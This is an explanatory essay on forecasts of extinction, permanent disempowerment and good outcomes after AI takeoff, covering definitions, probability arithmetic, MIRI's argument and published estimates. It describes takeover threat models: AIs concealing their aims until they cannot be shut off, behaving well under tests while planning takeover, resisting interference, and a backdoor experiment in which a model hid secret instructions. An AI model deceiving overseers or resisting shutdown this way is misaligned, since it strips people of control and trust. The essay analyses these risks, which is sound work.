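# How likely are good, catastrophic and disempowering outcomes after AI takeoff?

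## The outcomes being forecast, and how probabilities are split among them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Forecasters who ask what would follow mostly divide their probability among three broad outcomes: humanity dies out, humanity survives but permanently loses its power to shape the future, or humanity flourishes and keeps that power. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because they disagree about what would happen and partly because they use the same words for different events.

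Some forecasters think takeoff is close. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AIs than employ the best human team in the world without AIs. A takeoff could then follow as AIs design better AIs, which design better ones in turn. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes superintelligence as a later milestone and defines it in almost the same way as above.

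Writers disagree about when to start measuring takeoff. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures the speed of takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, put more weight on an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate all of them. So two people who both predict a "three-year takeoff" may be describing different periods.

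### Takeover and the three outcomes

Misaligned AI is AI whose aims go seriously against what its developers or users intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power by means people would not have accepted had they understood them. For example, if AIs running a country's power grid and most of its weapons factories hid their aims until nobody could switch them off, then stopped taking orders, that would be a takeover even if nobody died. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, excludes cases where another human group controls the AIs, so a general who seizes a country with obedient AIs has carried out an ordinary coup. It also excludes cases where AIs acquire their power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals.

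Extinction means that every human is dead and no one continues in a form they would have accepted. In an early example from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The clause about an acceptable form covers some unusual cases. Under Redwood Research's definition, if an AI scans a person's brain and runs the mind on a computer, the person is alive if they consented, or would be fine with it on reflection, and dead otherwise. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would count as having killed everyone. Humanity would not count as extinct in this sense if it made an informed choice to stop existing when it could have carried on.

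Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently has almost no say over the future and almost none of the future's resources. People might live long and comfortable lives on Earth while AIs own nearly everything else, settle other stars and make every major decision. People could not change the AIs' course by voting or striking.

Humanity could be disempowered without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence as they hand economic, political and cultural roles to AI bit by bit. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people's work, and that this reason disappears once AI does the work better and more cheaply. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Firms and officials who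 keep human staff lose out to those who don't, and the firms that gain use their money to shape policy and opinion in favour of handing more roles to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich by today's standards, perhaps through share ownership or a basic income, but almost all economic activity comes to serve AI operations unrelated to human wants. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy looks wealthy by the usual measures. Absolute disempowerment could progress to extinction, so gradual disempowerment is best treated as a process with more than one possible outcome.

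The good outcome is eutopia, a very good future in which humanity is not disempowered. *Levels of Doom* (2025), by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, uses the word for a future in which biological humans get the resources and freedom to grow into far more capable beings if they choose to, with no hard limit on how much they matter in the long run. For example, a woman might spend a few centuries enhancing her mind until she can hold her own among superintelligences, while her brother stays as he is and has enough to live on. Neither dies of old age against their will. If AIs allowed the woman to grow only into an ornamental role, Nesov would call the result disempowerment, however pleasant it was. William MacAskill's near-best future is a stricter standard, since it requires most of the achievable value.

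A few possibilities fit none of the three outcomes. For example, a small group of people who control the first superintelligence might hold all power over the rest of humanity forever. A forecaster's probabilities for the three outcomes may therefore not add up to 100%.

### Existential catastrophe, and the case of the Solar System

Much of the literature groups the bad outcomes under the term "existential catastrophe". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts a risk as existential if it could cause the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently destroy most of that life's potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and extinction is one of four kinds. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology feasible. In the third, it reaches maturity in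 a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value is ever realized. In the fourth, it starts well but later ruins its prospects.

AIs could take over without anyone dying, leave the Solar System to humanity permanently and keep the rest of the reachable universe, which Nesov puts at about four billion galaxies. A billion people living on Earth for another billion years would have 10^18 years of life in total. Bostrom's lower bound for the years of biological human life that the accessible universe could support is 10^34. Humanity could do better with the whole Solar System, but even a million times as many years of life would be one ten-billionth of that lower bound. If value grows with the number of good lives, as Bostrom assumes for simplicity, this future achieves a tiny part of what was possible, which makes it a flawed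 realisation of the third kind and therefore an existential catastrophe.

By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, so AIs built on Earth could be part of it. The Solar System case is therefore a catastrophe only if the AIs do little of value with the other galaxies. The loss might be modest if they filled those galaxies with happy, conscious beings. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even human extinction need not be catastrophic from an impartial point of view, provided the AI that replaces humans has the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Calling a future an existential catastrophe is therefore partly a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts for the third and fourth kinds.

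Many people would not call the Solar System case doom. It might be a large improvement on life today, and the galaxies humanity would miss out on don't belong to anyone now. People who compare it with what humanity could have had would see an almost total loss.

Another objection is to the word "existential" itself. People who call a war existential for a country mean that it could destroy the country, and they would feel misled if the word turned out to mean slower growth. On this view, "existential" should cover only the loss of existence, which "extinction" already describes. Greaves has some sympathy with the objection, but answers that at most it shows the broader idea needs a better name. The idea is useful because people who study these risks worry about several futures that seem about as bad as extinction, such as a world dictatorship that never ends, or a nuclear war after which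 the survivors farm at subsistence level for the rest of history. One could also say that a flourishing future goes out of existence in those cases. Greaves keeps the word for continuity with earlier writing.

### How one set of beliefs gives two very different figures

P(doom) is an informal term for the probability of disaster from AI, and people use it to mean different things. *Levels of Doom* divides the possible outcomes into eutopia, disempowerment and extinction, and attributes most of the confusion to disempowerment. Some people assume that everyone would die soon after being disempowered. Others feel they have little power now and are doing fine, so disempowerment sounds to them much like a good future.

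Nesov's example is a P(doom) of 20% held together with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. There is no contradiction in it. The speaker reserves "doom" for extinction and similarly extreme outcomes, and gives those 20%. Another 70–78% goes to futures in which people live on with a drastically reduced share of what they could have had. That leaves 2–10% for everything better. A listener who hears only "20%" may well assume that the other 80% is good news. (Nesov also thinks that humanity will most likely survive without power, so for him the middle level is where most of the probability lies.)

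The ambiguity of "doom" also confuses arguments. Nesov describes someone who argues that AI will probably kill everyone and is told that AIs would keep a few people alive. Even if that reply is correct, much of the original argument may still hold, because many of the reasons to expect extinction are equally reasons to expect disempowerment. Conversely, someone who argues for aiming at eutopia can face listeners who think disempowerment would be nearly as good and much easier to achieve. Nesov proposes dropping the word "doom" and giving a separate probability for permanent disempowerment.

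### What the probabilities mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes probability as a physical feature of the world from probability as a person's degree of confidence. The chance that a radium atom decays within a year, roughly 0.0004, is physical and does not depend on what anyone thinks. Forecasts of takeoff are degrees of confidence, also called subjective probabilities, and there are no past takeoffs from which to calculate how often disaster follows.

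Subjective probabilities need not be arbitrary. Bostrom defines the relevant probability as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because it had some probability of happening given what was known at the time. A probability estimate should also allow for model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the reasoning behind the estimate is sound.

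These probabilities are hard to check. If humanity flourishes after takeoff, that won't show that a forecaster who gave extinction a 20% chance was wrong. Superforecasters are people who have made accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, on many questions whose answers later became known. Takeoff is a single question, and some outcomes would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts.

Most careful estimates go by way of conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The formula is P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 1/2, so the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3. To get an overall chance of extinction, a forecaster can split the future into cases that cover everything without overlapping, and add up what each case contributes. Mathematicians call this the law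 of total probability. With takeover as the dividing line it reads:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(extinction given no takeover)

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives takeover a 30% chance. The forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 40% if takeover happens and 2% if it doesn't, perhaps because of a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

| Branch | Calculation | Probability |
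|---|---|---|
| Takeover, then extinction | 0.30 × 0.40 | 12% |
| Takeover, humanity survives | 0.30 × 0.60 | 18% |
| No takeover, extinction anyway | 0.70 × 0.02 | 1.4% |
| No takeover, humanity survives | 0.70 × 0.98 | 68.6% |

The first and third rows add up to a 13.4% chance of extinction. This forecaster's 40% is the chance of extinction given takeover, so quoting it without that condition overstates the overall chance about threefold. The second row is permanent disempowerment, if the takeover lasts. The last row includes gradual disempowerment and permanent human dictatorship as well as eutopia, and a fuller tree would separate them.

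A second forecaster might give takeover a 14% chance, extinction given takeover 90%, and extinction given no takeover 1%. The total probability of extinction is then 13.5%, almost the same as the first forecaster's. But the first forecaster gives an 18% chance that people survive under AI rule, while the second gives 1.4%. Their similar extinction totals don't show how much they disagree about how likely AIs are to seize power and what AIs would do with it.

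### What to fix before comparing two estimates

Three older figures show how easily a comparison goes wrong. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 Bostrom described 10–20% as fairly typical among people who had examined the question. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) arrived at about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Someone who lined these up might conclude that worry fell for twenty years and then began to recover. They can't support that conclusion, because they answer different questions. Before comparing any two estimates a reader has to fix four things:

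- the outcome
- the deadline
- the cause
- whether the figure assumes that powerful AI is built

All three figures are for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. In Carlsmith's argument, the catastrophe comes about through the disempowerment of humanity, which people could survive.

The forecasts have different deadlines. Bostrom's 2002 figure has none, the 2013 range covers this century, and Carlsmith's stops at 2070. A deadline can also be set relative to an event. Redwood Research's definition of extinction, for example, allows 300 years from the takeover. Another forecaster might count only the acute risk period, which runs from the first AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe until that danger is low and stays low. Deadlines are hard to apply to permanent outcomes, because nobody can observe permanence by a given date. Greaves notes that an observer writing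 soon after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. "Permanent disempowerment by 2100" therefore has to mean that by 2100 humanity has entered a condition it will in fact never leave.

The forecasts differ even more in which causes they count. Both of Bostrom's figures cover every source of existential risk, including nuclear war and engineered disease, while Carlsmith's covers only AIs that seek power. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed everyone, some forecasters would count it as extinction from AI and others as bioterrorism. Greenblatt's definition excludes this case because it counts only deaths caused by a takeover.

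Forecasts also differ in what they are conditional on. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 13.4% if someone builds superintelligence this century, and the chance that someone does at 75%. If no weaker AI could cause extinction, the unconditional chance is about 10%, and the forecaster could report either figure without changing their view. Carlsmith's estimate is unconditional, so it already allows for the possibility that nobody builds such AI before 2070. Forecasts can also be conditional on policy. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who expects governments to impose one can accept their reasoning and still forecast a later year.

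## The view that extinction is nearly certain

Some researchers believe that a takeoff in the near future would almost certainly kill everyone. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They make their case for general readers in MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) and in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

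The book's title leaves out a condition. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It thinks that people could in principle build a safe superintelligence, but that learning how might take several generations of researchers. It therefore wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. Someone who expects such a ban to succeed could accept MIRI's whole argument and still think humanity will probably survive.

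### The published probabilities

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. In August 2025 Soares told The Times that it was "at least 95%" if current trends continue (*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says*, 2025). Yudkowsky's reported estimates are higher. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls Yudkowsky saying, when they first met, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter. Shariatmadari's Guardian article, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), put Yudkowsky's prediction "north of 99%". Neither report of Yudkowsky's estimate gives a deadline or a condition.

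Two older estimates by Soares are more precise about what they cover. One is in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a response to the 2021 report that arrived at about 5%. Soares gave an 85% chance that developers would be able to build powerful, planning AI by 2070, a 95% chance that safe versions would then be much harder to build than dangerous but tempting ones, and a 95% chance that the dangerous ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%. Without the first number it is 90%, so more than half of the remaining 23% came from the possibility that developers would not be able to build such AI by 2070. Soares told Carlsmith that the odds would be much better if it came after 2070.

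The other estimate is from July 2022. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The estimate excludes deliberate misuse of AI and already accounts for the chance that humanity somehow avoids the problem.

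Yudkowsky now advises people not to use P(doom), and would rather ask them what minimum policy would prevent extinction. In the discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant objected that any policy leaves some probability of extinction. If so, people would still have to decide what probability is acceptable before they could answer his question.

### Why training might produce the wrong aims

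MIRI first claims that AI progress won't stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero, an AI that plays the board game Go, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human. MIRI also expects capable AIs to have aims, meaning only that they keep steering towards some outcome when things get in their way. If an opponent blocks one of its plans, the chess program Stockfish finds another, without having any feelings about chess. Companies want AI that can run long projects in a messy world, and an AI that gave up at the first obstacle would be useless for that.

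Carlsmith questioned whether every useful AI must plan in this general way. A squirrel hides nuts for the winter but doesn't take every other step that might help it survive, and an AI might be skilled in the same limited way. Soares replied with an example from protein design. Suppose engineers train a model to predict where every atom in an enzyme will be. Most of the model's score comes from atoms in the middle of the molecule, but the enzyme's usefulness may depend on a few atoms where it binds to other molecules. An AI that designs an enzyme for a particular job has to focus on those few atoms, which Soares counts as planning. He agreed that a squirrel-like AI able to end the danger would be humanity's best hope, but doubted that anyone could build one.

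Developers can't write the aims they want directly into an AI. They adjust the numbers in a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and they can't tell from those numbers what its aims are. MIRI expects the AI to end up with aims that lead to good behaviour during training but not later. It mainly compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which steered them towards nourishing food when food was scarce. The same taste now draws people to less nourishing foods, such as Oreos and Doritos, the examples Soares gave on the Clearer Thinking podcast in October 2025. An AI's helpfulness might likewise come from aims that no longer make it helpful once it has more options.

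More training might not help. If developers reject every AI whose visible reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with AIs whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see. Developers also train AIs using people's ratings of the AIs' answers, but this stops working when people can't tell whether a plan is good.

Critics have particularly objected to the comparison with evolution. In the comments on *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of the book, one reader called the comparison a reasonable aid to intuition but not a decisive argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares said too little about how evolution differs from reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding what it does well). Another reader suggested that the real arguments were in the book's online supplement. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the difference between natural selection and AI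 training among the questions that the printed chapter answers.

Nobody guided human evolution or checked the results, so selective breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training. Dog breeders who chose animals for their temperament got mostly friendly dogs. But the dogs never became smarter than their breeders, so this success doesn't show that the method would work on a superintelligence.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligence might well cause extinction but doesn't think this is nearly certain. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests that people might design superintelligent AI to be humble and cautious, or that AIs might preserve much of what is valuable in humanity and be worthy descendants. MIRI would presumably reply to the first suggestion that nobody knows how to make an AI that stays humble. The second suggestion depends partly on values,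 since it treats some futures without biological humans as acceptable.

### Why almost any aim could be deadly

An AI that aimed to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers. It would prove fewer if its developers gave it a different aim, and none if someone switched it off. The same reasoning applies to an AI that aimed to make paint or win at chess, so AIs with very different aims would all have reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. But an AI could gather resources without killing anyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* notes that the case for extinction needs a stronger claim, that a wide range of aims would favour strategies that kill everyone if the AI got the chance.

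MIRI gives several reasons to believe the stronger claim. People depend on air, water, sunlight and farmland, which a superintelligence could put to other uses. People could also build a second superintelligence with different aims, so the first might want to remove them as a threat. Even if it didn't see them as a threat, it might fill the Earth with machinery whose waste heat made the planet uninhabitable within months. None of this requires the superintelligence to hate people.

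The law of comparative advantage says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because it frees up time for surgery. Some people therefore hope that a superintelligence would keep humans around to trade with. MIRI answers that the law doesn't protect the weaker party when the stronger one would gain more by taking what it has. For example, after people invented the car, they stopped using most horses for work and turned the surplus ones into glue.

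Others hope that the AI would care about people a little, as many humans care a little about wildlife. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's supplement, that an AI's concern for people would get mixed up with its other preferences. Someone who loves nature might still want to remove the parasites, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to alter people. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations and think the real future would be stranger.

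The examples are stronger evidence against eutopia than for extinction. People who lived under the values of the 2020s forever would be permanently disempowered but still alive. Soares and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research have debated how likely AIs would be to leave survivors.

### Could people win?

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week, each would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects them to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century. It accepts that physical experiments would slow them, but points out that space probe designers make do with few tests by planning carefully and running simulations. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it could win, and perhaps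 to prepare several attacks at once.

In a comment on Soares's 2022 post, titotal objected that Soares had treated the defeat of humanity as close to certain without listing it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that humans are poor at science compared with what is possible, because evolution never selected their brains for it. The average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. Bensinger also pointed to Go, where AIs went from their first win against a professional to never losing to one in about a year, and called this a strong hint rather than proof. Go is an unusually favourable case for AI, since a program can practise by playing itself millions of times and learn at once whether it won, but can't practise taking over a country that way.

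Carlsmith had doubts about the weapons that many takeover stories rely on, such as engineered germs, microscopic machines or an unlimited ability to hack computers, and found the stories harder to tell without them. Soares thought that those technologies would easily be enough, as would direct manipulation of human minds or physical effects that nobody has discovered yet. Carlsmith also wondered whether capabilities would arrive suddenly. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved over decades. If AI improves that gradually, then by the time one AI tries to take over, others may be strong enough to help people defend themselves.

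Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare in December 2025, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't establish what will happen before the first superhuman AI. If companies had AIs as good as their best researchers for two years before anyone built a superintelligence, they could put thousands of copies to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended aims, and use others to watch for sabotage. MIRI considers it unsafe to rely on misaligned AIs for such difficult work. Someone who thinks those AIs would be reliable enough to help should therefore put the chance of extinction well below MIRI's figure.

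### Only one chance

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing the cause. MIRI argues that this won't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Developers can test weaker AIs, or test a strong one where it can do no harm, but a misaligned AI that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could take over. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse great power in real life.

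People can often learn a lot from a test even when real conditions will differ from it. A company can learn most of what it needs to know about a rocket engine by firing it on the ground, because an engine can't detect that it is being tested and change how it runs. MIRI's argument therefore depends on the further claim that AIs will be deceptive, or that new problems will appear only at the highest levels of ability. As evidence of deception, MIRI cites an experiment from January 2024 in which the AI company Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during later evaluations. The experiment is evidence that an AI can hide its intentions, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce hidden intentions, because the researchers put them there on purpose.

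Critics also complain that no observation could count against the theory. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the critiques of the book. If misaligned AIs imitate the good behaviour of safe ones, we can't tell them apart by how they behave. Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to predict how a takeover would happen, and in *Resources for Part II* they say that the book's extinction scenario "isn't a prediction".

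MIRI answers that not knowing the details doesn't make the odds even. A lottery player doesn't know which numbers will come up, but their chance of winning isn't 50%. This is correct, but lottery players know roughly how many tickets lose, and nobody has a comparable count for the aims that training might produce.

### From a likely disaster to a nearly certain one

A reader could find every step of MIRI's argument convincing and still not conclude that extinction is 95% likely. Suppose the reader gives a 90% chance to each of four claims, assuming the earlier ones are true: training produces the wrong aims, those aims make killing everyone useful, the AI can do it, and nobody gets a chance to correct the mistake. The chance that all four are true is about 66%. To reach 95%, the reader would have to be almost 99% sure of each.

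Some sympathetic readers are less certain of extinction. A *Book Review* on LessWrong endorses the book's thesis as probably true and amends its title to "everyone (probably) dies". Scott Alexander's *Book Review* contrasts MIRI's "moral clarity" with the uncertainty of most people in AI safety, including Alexander. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book against a charge of overconfidence by pointing out that it argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. That defence is fair, but it means that the very high probabilities need support from outside the book.

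Soares's 2022 post supplies some. Many people think of disaster as a conjunction, a list of things that must all happen, and every item they add makes it look less likely. Soares thinks of it as a disjunction, where any one of many failures is enough. It is the good outcome that needs a long list of things to go right. The post's list is longer than this, but eight of its requirements are roughly as follows:

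1. There is some way to use early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world.
2. A leading AI organisation knows of it and accepts it.
3. That organisation has enough time, because its rivals are years behind or equally careful.
4. Governments don't get in the way.
5. Researchers foresee every deadly technical problem.
6. They solve those problems in time, largely without an AGI to study.
7. The organisation can tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure.
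8. Nobody leaks or steals the technology.

If each of the eight requirements has an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance that all eight are met is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The probability of ruin is then about 83%, even though each requirement on its own will probably be met.

The requirements aren't independent, as Soares acknowledges. A world careful enough to prevent leaks is probably also better at telling real solutions from fake ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity handles AI competently. If it does, each requirement has a 95% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall. But the chance of meeting all eight is 66% in the first case and 3% in the second, which averages to 35%, about twice the earlier figure. If the requirements were always met or missed together, the chance of success would be 80%.

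| Assumption | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| All eight needed, independent, 80% each | 17% |
| All eight needed, 50% chance of a competent world | 35% |
| All eight needed, perfectly correlated, 80% each | 80% |
| Any seven of the eight are enough, independent, 80% each | 50% |
| All eight needed, 10% chance of a competent world | 10% |

The fourth row is there because Soares also accepts that some successes can make up for other failures. For example, a very good technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. If humanity could fail at any one of the eight and still succeed overall, its chances would triple.

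The last row comes closest to Soares's own view. It keeps the 95% and 65% figures but lowers the chance of a competent world to one in ten, which brings the probability of ruin to about 90%. Soares says humanity's competence is the one variable that could invalidate the whole argument, and that adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance of being wrong about it. The post's evidence is mostly about the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as Soares describes it, the US government banned private testing and told citizens not to use protective equipment. A commenter replied that an early AI accident might prompt a huge effort to prevent a worse one. Soares had already called that wishful thinking, given how the world responded to the pandemic.

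Another assumption behind the list, which titotal criticized, is that a failure means ruin. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving after failing one of the requirements, perhaps by defeating the first misaligned AI, the 17% in the first row would rise to 58%.

Soares criticised Carlsmith's report for dividing the problem the other way, into conditions for catastrophe. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 prediction, made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking only how it might avoid a catastrophe leads to estimates of the risk that are too low. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, since the chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe must add up to 100%. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe using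 one list of conditions and 17% for survival using the other has made a mistake in at least one of the lists.

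## The view that AI takeover is a substantial risk but not the likeliest outcome

Many AI safety researchers think misaligned AIs could well take over but probably won't. Their estimates for takeover or extinction are mostly between 10% and 40%. They accept much of MIRI's account of how training could go wrong, but aren't sure it will. They also expect people to get some warning and to have AI's help with the problem.

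### Paul Christiano's breakdown

In April 2023, Paul Christiano published the clearest breakdown of the view that AI takeover is a substantial risk but not the most likely outcome. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training AIs on people's ratings of their answers.

He gave AI takeover a 22% chance, made up of a 15% chance that AIs built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those AIs don't but build even smarter ones that eventually do. He counted as takeover any world governed by AIs that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He didn't say how the AIs had to gain power, so his figure may include cases where they gain it through trade, which Greenblatt's definition excludes.

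Christiano estimated a 20% chance that more than half of humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 of the 20 percentage points to AI takeover and the other 9 to disasters such as a more destructive war or terrorist attack, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid changes that follow it.

His highest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years. This is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes and 15% for futures that go permanently wrong in some other way. For example, people might drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments they can't undo.

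These totals overlap, because a takeover that kills most people counts towards all three. Split into separate outcomes, they look like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AIs take over and most people die | 11% |
| AIs take over and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die in a war or other disaster | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but the future is spoiled in another way | 15% |
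| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows are equal, so Christiano thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill most people. He published the breakdown largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. People could have reported his P(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what they meant by "doom".

The 54% in the last row includes futures that are terrible for a long time but not irreversibly spoiled, so it isn't the chance of eutopia. For example, if a dictator used AI to rule the world for a thousand years and then lost power, humanity could still recover.

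The estimates allow for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. Christiano thought that without any such effort, the chance that human-built AIs take over would be about 50% instead of 15%, so he expected these efforts to remove about 70% of the risk. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought a takeover would eventually be perhaps 80–90% likely. He warned that "no effort" is hard to define. For example, a company that trains its product to follow instructions is arguably already doing some safety work.

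Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These estimates imply that he expected a higher average yearly risk in the second and third years than in the first.

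Two months later Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years, and that it would be "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that governments would slow development down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

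In an interview on 16 November about the year ahead (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed. He also said there was about a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down.

If only a superintelligence could take over so soon, then of every 100 futures in which developers race, about 33 would have a superintelligence within the year and more than 10 would have a takeover. A superintelligence would therefore lead to a takeover within the year more than 30% of the time.

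The Next Web's headline gave Christiano's answer as "about 10%", which is more exact than what he said. In ratio terms, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so even his September estimate of 4% would fit his answer. But other evidence suggests that his view had changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's AIs had produced in about a month.

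These figures don't show how far his overall estimate has moved since 2023, because the old 22% had no calendar deadline. In 2023 he gave takeover about a 50% chance if nobody tried to avoid it. In 2026 he again gave it about a 50% chance, but this time within three years and if developers went as fast as they could. The main change may be in how soon he expects the danger.

Christiano's September statement also comes close to MIRI's position on one question, since he expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He is more hopeful than MIRI because he thinks developers might slow down or improve alignment first. He also says only that most people *could* die if humanity loses control.

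### Other recent estimates

Several other well-known estimates are in the same range. Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt works. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Along with Scott Alexander, they were answering quite different questions:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
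| Greenblatt | 2026 | Misaligned AIs take over | None given | Around 40% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | Misalignment disrupts "your" life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Maybe 20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
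| Alexander | 2026 | The first AIs that humans can't stop want to eliminate humanity | None given | 20% |

Greenblatt's 40% estimate for AI takeover includes takeovers that many people survive. Without a takeover, Greenblatt doesn't expect humans to lose their power to AIs, except to successors that people choose. The bad outcomes that remain in the other 60% are war and human dictatorship.

Shlegeris puts the chance of AI takeover at 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. Together, these imply about a 9% chance of extinction from takeover, which is close to Hubinger's 10%. But Hubinger gave only a lower bound, so the real gap could still be large.

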